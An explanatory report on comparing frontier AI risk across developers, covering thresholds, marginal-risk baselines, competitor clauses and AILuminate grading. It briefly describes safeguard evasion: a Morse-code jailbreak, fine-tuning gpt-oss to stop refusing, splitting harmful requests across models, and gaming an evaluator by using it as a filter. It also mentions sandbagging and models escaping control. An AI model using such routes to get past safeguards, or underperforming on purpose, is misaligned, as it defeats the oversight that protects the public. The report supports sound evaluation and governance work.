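# Public Baseline Models and Shared Test Suites for Comparing Frontier AI Risk Across Developers

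## What comparing risk across developers requires

AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publish findings when they release a model. Each company chooses its own tests, runs them in its own way and judges the results by its own written policy. Two proposals for making the findings comparable are a public baseline model, which gives every tester the same model to measure against, and a shared test suite, which every developer runs.

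Two releases from November 2026 show the difficulty. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, announcing it in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November with a system card reporting its tests of the model, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Both companies placed their models below their upper biological threshold. OpenAI rated Astra High for biological and chemical capability, one level below Critical, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the second of its biology thresholds, and Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

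Anthropic and OpenAI looked at quite different things. Anthropic's evidence included an exercise in which participants, including teams of experts, wrote reports with the model's help. Some worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and others on one about rare earths. In the results that thezvi quotes, 13 of the 16 people in the phage scenario said they could not have done the task within 16 hours without the model, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights several exploratory tests of OpenAI's model. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. In another test, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory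 workflow the model could carry out on its own. Someone who has read both accounts still cannot tell which model would be more useful to a person building a weapon.

### Frameworks and thresholds

The policies behind these judgements are safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which capabilities call for which safeguards. They apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts thirteen organisations because it includes Shanghai AI Lab. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework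 that describes how they define and assess their thresholds.

A capability threshold describes an ability that, once a model has it, commits the developer to stronger protection. For example, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said a model would reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it had either of two abilities. The first is finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. The second is planning and executing a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

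Most thresholds, like this one, are written in words rather than set as numbers. METR names xAI and Magic as the companies that rely heavily on benchmark scores. At the others, someone has to judge whether the results meet the threshold's description. After reading Anthropic's November card, thezvi complained that he could not tell what higher number would have triggered CB-2.

The wording of thresholds also differs between companies. In METR's collection, OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help to novices in making known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's lowest level concerns actors with low to medium resources and counts the expected harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. Microsoft's High level covers an expert with a PhD working on a novel threat, or a person of medium skill working on a known one. Companies also revise their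 thresholds. Anthropic's upper threshold in METR's collection concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. By September, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the upper threshold was a model that could functionally replace rare expert talent. "Below the threshold" therefore means something different at each company, and sometimes its meaning at the same company has changed a year later.

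### Capability, propensity, safeguard and risk

Thresholds are about capability, but the public mostly cares about risk, which also depends on two other things. Suppose a man with an undergraduate degree in biology wants to make a dangerous virus. His plan depends on buying DNA from a supplier that screens orders for dangerous sequences, so he asks a chatbot how to get past the screening.

A model's capability is whether it could, if nothing held it back, give working advice to someone who wants to use biology to cause harm. Its propensity is what it tends to do when asked for that advice, such as help, refuse or give a deliberately poor answer. A safeguard is anything the developer puts in place to keep the help from reaching that person, such as training the model to refuse, a classifier (a separate program that reads the exchange and blocks it), or a rule that only vetted customers get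 biology answers. Risk is the chance that such people cause harm, together with how bad the harm would be. It depends on capability, propensity and safeguards, but also on many factors unrelated to the model, including how many such people there are, whether they have the laboratory skills, and whether suppliers catch their orders.

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had early access to several variants of one OpenAI model, all with the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained parameters) but with different safeguards. It tested them with a set of requests for help in evading screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the external classifiers switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout,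 so a tester with access only to those would not have found the underlying weakness. The case also shows that the terms "safeguard" and "propensity" overlap. A trained refusal is a safeguard that works by changing a propensity, so developers can report the same behaviour under either heading.

Researchers assess capability and propensity separately because they require different evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats assessing a system's tendency to use dangerous capabilities as a separate task from eliciting them, and as necessary for estimating how likely harm is. As an example of how narrow a tendency can be, it cites a system that reliably provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release.

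Two products can have the same underlying capability but pose very different risks. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Comparing their underlying capability would show no difference between them and would not measure what an unknown user can get out of either product.

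### Three jobs for a reference

People who call for a common reference model may have any of at least three uses in mind, and each use places different requirements on the model.

A reference can be a common object that several evaluators measure. Teams that test the same AI model learn something about their methods, just as laboratories that weigh the same piece of metal learn something about their scales. If three teams report different scores, the differences come from chance or from the teams' methods, since the model has not changed. The model must therefore be identical for every team and stay that way. It hardly matters whether the model is safe, but it must be good enough at the task to score above zero and not so good that it gets everything right.

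A reference can also serve as a bar, a minimum level of safety for new models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers already use earlier models this way, a practice called relative capability assessment. A new model can pass if it is broadly less capable than a model the developer has judged safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model that specific safeguards have made safe and the developer gives it similar ones. An older rule in European transport regulation, which Williams and colleagues translate as "globally at least as good", similarly requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The safe reference models in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also serve as a bar. This use depends on the reference model's own safety, which somebody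 must have established beforehand.

The reference can also be a starting point for measuring added risk, which developers call marginal risk. Williams and colleagues' list of possible starting points includes human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Several frameworks now allow comparison with a competitor's model. For this use, the starting point should be realistic, matching what an attacker would actually have if the new model did not exist.

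Suppose users have removed the refusals from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and it gives novices real help towards making a known pathogen. To use invented figures, 10% of novices succeed in a simulated exercise unaided, 30% with the open-weight model, and 31% with a new model that a company wants to release.

An open-weight model is close to ideal as a shared reference for comparison, because every laboratory can run the same file this year and next, and refusals do not interfere with measuring its capabilities. It is unfit as a safety threshold, since a new model could be very dangerous and still pass. The new model in the example would fail by one percentage point, and a version at 29% would pass. If the open-weight model is the baseline for added risk, the new model adds one percentage point, compared with 21 if the baseline is a world without AI.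 The smaller figure is right if attackers do use the open-weight model, but misleading if few of them have the skill to set it up.

Conversely, a small closed model with a long, clean record might make a decent bar. But if only its developer can run it, it cannot serve as a common object for comparison, and if it is much weaker than the models attackers can already download, it is a poor starting point.

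### The argument in five premises

Now suppose that two developers have both published a score for dangerous biology. Developer A's model scores lower than developer B's, and A's safeguards look at least as strong. The conclusion people want to draw is that A's model is the less risky of the two. It follows only with the help of five premises:

1. The tests were the same.
2. Elicitation was equally good for both models.
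3. The score measures the dangerous capability.
4. Capability and safeguards together indicate the risk.
5. The version that the developers tested is the version in use.

If one of them fails, A's lower score is compatible with A's model being the more dangerous.

Two developers can give their models identical questions and still run different tests, because the dataset version, the grading rules or the policy on what counts as a harmful answer may differ. Tests can also change within one company. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that readers should not generally treat scores from its earlier cards as directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. Some tests use private material, such as the unpublished experiments in Bio-Probe, and a rival could run the same test only if OpenAI shared it.

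Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. It includes the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory during a test, which can shift a score considerably. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompting techniques on all the models in a comparison, repeating runs with varied prompts, and comparing models at similar stages of development. It also advises checking whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. However, identical methods do not ensure equally good elicitation, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Testers need to get equally close to each model's maximum capability, which nobody observes directly.

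When outsiders do the testing, the condition also applies to their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. It proposes three levels of access, from black-box use with minimal information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later and its final report on 13 November. For the premise to hold between this assessment and another outside one, the other team would have needed conditions about as good.

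The premise about measurement links a test score to a harm. Much of the testing relies on proxies. For biology, Frontier Model Forum mentions LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research tasks, and WMDP, a set of questions on knowledge that may interest malicious actors. Other assessments test for the harm more directly. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether the model has a specific skill that experts believe an attacker could not succeed without, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a stand-in for a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success rates. The further a test is from the harm, the more steps it takes to infer capability from the score. A comparison also requires that inference to hold equally well for both models, which it would not if the questions had been in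 one model's training data.

To judge a model's risk, a reader needs separate evidence of what it can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns against publishing only results from models with safeguards applied, since these models look less dangerous than they would be if someone got round the safeguards. Results without safeguards have the opposite problem, because they leave out protections that the deployed model has. When OpenAI reports how well GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, prompts that aim to get round a model's refusals, it tests the main model without the classifiers that surround it in production, and says that this measures only one layer of protection. Developers infer risk from capability and safeguards because they have little other evidence. Williams and colleagues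 note that catastrophes are rare and depend on context, which makes the total risk hard to quantify. But this approach leaves out other factors that affect risk, including the number of users, and Williams and colleagues expect accidents, at least, to increase with that number.

The last premise is that a score belongs to the model it is attributed to. Developers keep changing a model while others test it, as OpenAI did with the variant that SecureBio had found too willing to help. According to thezvi, the model that METR examined before the release of Mythos 5.2 was an early version, stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A public product may also use more than one model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Anthropic serves an answer from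 an older model, Opus 5, instead. An outsider who sends Fable a list of dangerous biology questions could therefore get some of the answers from Opus 5, and would need to know which ones before attributing the score to either model.

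## Which baseline marginal risk is measured from

In the invented trial with novices, the new model raised their success rate by either 21 percentage points or 1 percentage point, depending on the baseline. Both figures describe marginal risk, which is the risk with the new model minus the risk at a chosen baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk with the new model.

Developers have a good reason to work with marginal risk, since they can measure something close to it. A trial can show that novices do better with a model than without it, even if nobody knows how many novices will try to make a pathogen. But if a developer reports only the difference, readers can't tell how dangerous the baseline already was.

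*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A step from 30% to 31% in the novice trial is a relative increase of about 3%, the same as a step from 0.30% to 0.31%, which is a hundred times smaller in absolute terms.

### Five candidate baselines

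Suppose the company repeats the trial with more groups of novices and gives each group a different tool. The figures are again invented.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed | Added by the new model, at 31% |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 10% | 21 points |
| The technology of 2023 | 12% | 19 points |
| The developer's previous model | 26% | 5 points |
| The best model anyone can download | 30% | 1 point |
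| A competitor's closed model | 33% | −2 points |

People without AI are the right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has added to the risk. This baseline also stays roughly constant from year to year. But attackers now have AI, so comparing a new model with this baseline overstates how much its release would change the risk.

A baseline set at a fixed past year works in much the same way and is easier to write into a policy. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns work for which a well-resourced team would "otherwise" have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's High threshold similarly uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

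The developer's previous model is the most convenient baseline, since the developer has both models and can test them in the same way. But if attackers already had a better tool than the previous model, the difference between the two models' results doesn't measure how much the new model helps them.

For misuse, the best downloadable model is often the most realistic baseline, but this baseline rises as developers release better models. A company that waits six months may find that its unchanged model now adds less risk.

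With the competitor's closed model as the baseline, the company in the table could say that its release leaves novices slightly worse off than the competitor's product does. But it usually cannot switch off the competitor's safeguards to test the model without them, so in practice the 33% would be partly a guess. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also asks whether to count the systems that competitors are expected to release. If companies did count them, each might behave recklessly in part because it expected the others to.

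### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology available in 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The first two rows of the table are pre-AI baselines and the last two are post-AI. The developer's previous model does not fit neatly into either type, though it changes with each release, as a post-AI baseline does.

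Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently specify which type of baseline they used. The problem seems to have persisted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers as still using a mixture of baselines.

Alaga and Chen worry mainly about a drift towards post-AI baselines, under which each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose that ten models come out one after another, from any mix of companies, and that each is 10% riskier than the best model available at the time. Every developer can correctly report an increase of 10%, but after the tenth release the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. If the original risk was a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, it is now about 2.6%, and no single release added more than a quarter of a percentage point. With the baseline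 fixed at the start, the developer of the third model would have had to report an increase of 33%, and the developer of the tenth an increase of 159%.

The calculation assumes that the world's defences don't change. If DNA suppliers screen orders better than they used to, or defenders use the same models to find and fix software flaws, then the true risk has grown by less than 2.6 times, and a comparison with an old baseline can miss this. Neither type of baseline is enough by itself, but publishing both figures would show how much risk the latest step added and how much the industry has added since the fixed date. Alaga and Chen make the more modest recommendation that developers state which type they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

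### What the companies' policies allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London found that at least six of the thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors, which is one kind of post-AI baseline. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Amazon asked whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include other companies' models. Microsoft considered what a model adds to currently available open-weight models, among other things. Meta went further, because its critical threshold applied only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this would exempt both of two equally dangerous models, since an attacker could use either one.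 Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test in practice.

The other three companies wrote clauses about relaxing their own protections:

- Anthropic's version 2.2, of May 2025, covered the case where another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and said that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.
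- OpenAI's version 2, of April 2025, required the company to "rigorously confirm" that a rival had released or developed a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust its own, provided that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promised to announce the change, to share supporting information and to remain "more protective than the other AI developer".
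- Google DeepMind's version 3.0, of September 2025, allowed lower security for a model without "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security. The company also described some safeguards as having much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

Anthropic's position has since changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. The old clause does not appear in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, but the reasoning behind it now supports the whole policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this included a commitment to pause if the measures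 were not ready in time. Anthropic now argues that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers, and that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates the safeguards it plans to maintain regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

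People disagree about how large a change this is. An Anthropic employee who had pushed for it wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee conceded that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied in the post's discussion on the forum LessWrong that the old text read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. The May 2025 clause lends some support to both views. It allowed for reckless competitors, but as an exception to a general rule that the company has now given up.

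The new policy regulates the use of marginal risk more closely than the old one. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal-risk grounds, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can no longer approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

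Anthropic also included commitments that use competitors to raise its standards. For example, if it had strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model could make a strong case for safety, it would delay its own work until it matched or exceeded them. "Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research to a degree the policy specifies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario applies.

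OpenAI's clause, from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is probably still in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company later said it was rewriting the document, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but in September it still used the framework to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. No successor seems to have appeared by early December. Google DeepMind's wording dates from September 2025 and may have changed since.

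### "A worse model is already public"

All three clauses rest on the thought that safeguards achieve little if an attacker can walk around them. This is a reasonable thought. If a rival's model gives the same help to anyone who asks, then strict refusals on a second model will turn away legitimate biologists, cost its developer money and customers, and leave the attacker where he was. The case is especially good for security against theft, because nobody needs to steal a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues read the EU's Code of Practice as permitting comparison with open models when a company decides on security, while leaving it unclear whether the same goes for safety measures. (For safety, the Code has its own device, the safe reference model.)

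Williams and colleagues set out three things a company must establish to rely on the argument. First, it must show that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. This is hard even for a company's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards while still working out whether the model had definitively passed the threshold that called for them. If a rival's model is closed, a company may know only what the rival has published, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. A company that overestimates the rival's model will wrongly conclude that it may relax its own safeguards.

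The second step is to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and outsiders cannot infer all of them from a model's behaviour. SecureBio needed special variants of an OpenAI model to distinguish the model's trained refusals from its external filters, and a competitor has no reason to expect that access. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards. Commercial pressure will tend to make developers underrate a rival's safeguards and overrate their own.

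Even if the company gets both of these right, it still has to show that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. For misuse, this depends on what attackers know and do. The man who wants to get past DNA screening may have heard only of the most famous chatbots, or may lack the skill to set up an open-weight model. If a famous chatbot relaxes its safeguards, he gets help that was already available elsewhere but that he would not have found.

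An attacker might also gain from using two models together. Williams and colleagues cite work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) on how adversaries can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone. One way is to divide a harmful request into parts that look harmless. Two models might also have different strengths, with one good at designing experiments and the other at explaining why they failed. A company that tests the models separately and compares the results could find them equally dangerous and still miss what an attacker could do with both. Williams and colleagues think a second risky model would probably help an attacker who already has one.

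Harms from accidents grow with the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of serious harm from bad medical advice. That makes 10 expected cases a year. If a company with 200 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, it would expect 200 cases. Its model is no worse than the rival's, yet the total rises from 10 to 210, assuming its old safeguards prevented nearly all such cases. The risk of losing control similarly grows with the number of models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is 1.99%, assuming their risks are independent. Williams and colleagues also fear that escaped models might make each other worse.

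*Marginal risk is BS*, a short post, attacks the concept itself. It replies to objections with an example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer stopped, the chance would still be 96%. Each can therefore claim a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, and the three claims add up to only 9.6 of the 99.2 points. If there were only one developer, the same conduct would add 80 points. The 3.2 figure is correct, and a developer deciding alone would want to know it. But each company's marginal risk falls as the others become more reckless, so it is a poor guide to whether the industry as a whole is acceptably safe. Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to make him ill.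 He would have fallen ill without the exposure at any single mine, but some jurisdictions hold all five liable anyway.

The competitive worry behind the clauses also deserves some weight. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei considers this a substantial delay, since only a few months often separate the leading US companies. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), likewise describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it meets the company's standards. So developers can exercise some restraint on their own, though six weeks is far from an open-ended pause. The competitor clauses could instead lead developers to lower their safeguards, with the least careful developer setting the level for everyone.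 OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would slow this decline, but the rival's standard would still determine how far OpenAI could lower its own.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The first two of GovAI's steps are much easier when the existing models are open-weight, because a company can download and test them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. After release, OpenAI could not withdraw the models or add filters to other people's copies, so *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to what the new model would add to existing technology.

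OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) poses two questions. The absolute question is whether an attacker could train the larger model to High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The marginal question is whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

To answer them, Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the larger model with reinforcement learning, which rewards desired answers, until it almost never refused an unsafe request. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and to answer questions from specialist datasets, including one on finding errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges,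 which are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer to recover.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which represented what attackers already had. They also compared them with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, using a version without refusals for the biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 would presumably be below High as well.

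In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other tests. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, though often by a small margin. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

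OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High even after this training. The company also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

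The main omission is that Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools, so they compared a worst-case version of gpt-oss with ordinary versions of the others. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so the omission does not undermine the conclusion that it added little risk. But the comparison did not show how dangerous the baseline was, and they acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. They partly made up for the missing tools by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The finding that other open models score at or near gpt-oss is based on the released version of gpt-oss without browsing, so it does not show how the models would compare after an attacker had modified all of them.

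The comparison used only test scores. Wallace and colleagues mention that models may also differ in how easily people can run or retrain them and in how often they make things up, any of which could matter to an attacker. They also warn that some of their confidence intervals were several percentage points wide. A model 10% better than one that scores 30% would score 33%, and a test with intervals that wide could easily miss the difference, so ten such improvements in a row could each be mistaken for no change.

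Wallace and colleagues urged developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical capability even if no single release added much risk. After gpt-oss was released in August 2025, for example, the next developer to assess marginal risk could include it in the baseline.

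## Judging a model by comparison with a reference model

A reference model can be used to measure added risk, as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, or to set a standard for new models. Two schemes already set standards this way. AILuminate, a benchmark for chatbots, grades a system by how often it gives harmful answers compared with two small open-weight models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI exempts a developer from some safety work on a new model if that model is about as safe as one that already counts as acceptable.

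### AILuminate's hazards and prompts

MLCommons, a nonprofit that grew out of a project to benchmark the speed of AI systems, launched the safety benchmark AILuminate in December 2024. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), none of the tested models had advance access to the prompts or to the evaluator that judged their answers.

The prompts cover twelve hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons). Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy violations and intellectual property infringement. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters, are hazards only in some settings. For example, a children's app and a service for adults would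 reasonably have different rules on sexual content.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines what counts as a violation. A chatbot may explain what a nerve agent is, but its answer must not "enable, encourage, or endorse" making one. It may repeat common knowledge that a search engine would turn up, and it may write a story in which a character urges an accomplice to rob a bank. Specialised advice is acceptable if it includes a disclaimer, and the raters do not check whether the advice is correct.

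The benchmark has 24,000 English prompts in two sets of 12,000, each with 1,000 per hazard. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool. Developers can use the practice set to look for weaknesses, and MLCommons has published a tenth of it. The official set, which determines the grade, stays hidden so that developers cannot tune their models to it. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for such tuning.

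Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker who adapts to the chatbot's replies, and every conversation ends after one answer.

MLCommons grades whole products. According to its FAQ, a system under test includes any filters, the standing instructions, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If a developer changes any of these in a way that affects the answers, MLCommons treats the result as a different system. This is a strict version of the premise that the tested version must be the one in use.

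### The automated evaluator

One official test produces 12,000 answers, too many for people to read every time, so MLCommons uses a group of language models to decide whether each answer is a violation. Some are open safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further, and others are general-purpose models given special instructions. Using several models reduces the risk that an evaluator favours systems from its own developer.

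For the training data, MLCommons collected several systems' answers to practice prompts and hired two companies to label them. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided. MLCommons also adjusted how each classifier handles doubtful cases, using a measure of uncertainty called entropy. If a classifier gives a probability *p* that an answer is a violation, the entropy is

H = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

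With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 when *p* is 50% and about 0.29 when *p* is 95%. Classifiers are more often right when their entropy is low. MLCommons can change how much uncertainty it tolerates to make a classifier miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms, or the reverse.

A secret rule then combines the classifiers' verdicts. MLCommons chose a rule that misses few violations and gives repeatable results. It checks the evaluator against human ratings of a small share of the answers. MLCommons does not disclose which models the evaluator uses, because a developer who had the evaluator could install it as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe product.

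Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator's caution leads to a high rate of false alarms. They consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. A system's margin of error can span more than one grade.

### Grades relative to a reference

MLCommons grades a model on the percentage of its answers that the evaluator counts as violations. Except at the top of the scale, it divides this percentage by that of a reference.

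MLCommons sets the reference using the systems it has tested that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It takes the two with the fewest violations and uses the higher of their violation rates. If those rates are 3% and 4%, the reference rate is 4%. MLCommons repeats this step for each hazard, so one model may set the reference for hate and the other for privacy.

The table gives the five grades and what they would require at two invented reference rates.

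| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | If the reference rate is 4% | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No comparison: at most 0.1% of answers | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times as many | Up to 2% | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 2% to 6% | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 6% to 12% | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times as many | 12% or more | 6% or more |

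Suppose a company's chatbot has a violation rate of 5% and the reference rate is 4%. The chatbot's rate is 1.25 times the reference rate, so it is graded "Good". A year later, better small models bring the reference rate down to 2%. The chatbot has not changed, but its rate is now 2.5 times the reference rate, so its grade drops to "Fair".

Using the same evaluator to judge the reference only partly makes up for the evaluator's false alarms, though Ghosh and colleagues argue that it largely does. Suppose the evaluator catches every real violation but also flags 2% of harmless answers. If the reference's true violation rate is 2% and the chatbot's is 3%, the evaluator will report about 4% and 5%. The true ratio is 1.5, which is "Fair", but the reported ratio is 1.25, which is "Good". A safer system with a true rate of 0.5% has a quarter of the reference's violations, but the evaluator would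 report about 2.5%, and the system would drop from "Very Good" to "Good". A system with no violations would be reported at 2% and could never be "Excellent".

Chance affects the grades on single hazards most. A violation rate of 5% means 600 violations in the whole test, and chance would rarely move that count by more than about 50. On one hazard, the same rate means only 50 violations in 1,000 answers. Chance could easily raise that to 60, which would lower the grade from "Good" to "Fair" against a fixed reference rate of 4%.

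### The published results

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English grades for 15 systems from 2024. None was "Excellent", and four were "Very Good": Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 MoE. Eight were "Good", including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Two Mistral models were "Fair", and both rose to "Good" when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their output. OLMo, an older model that MLCommons included as a control because its developer did less to make it safe, was "Poor".

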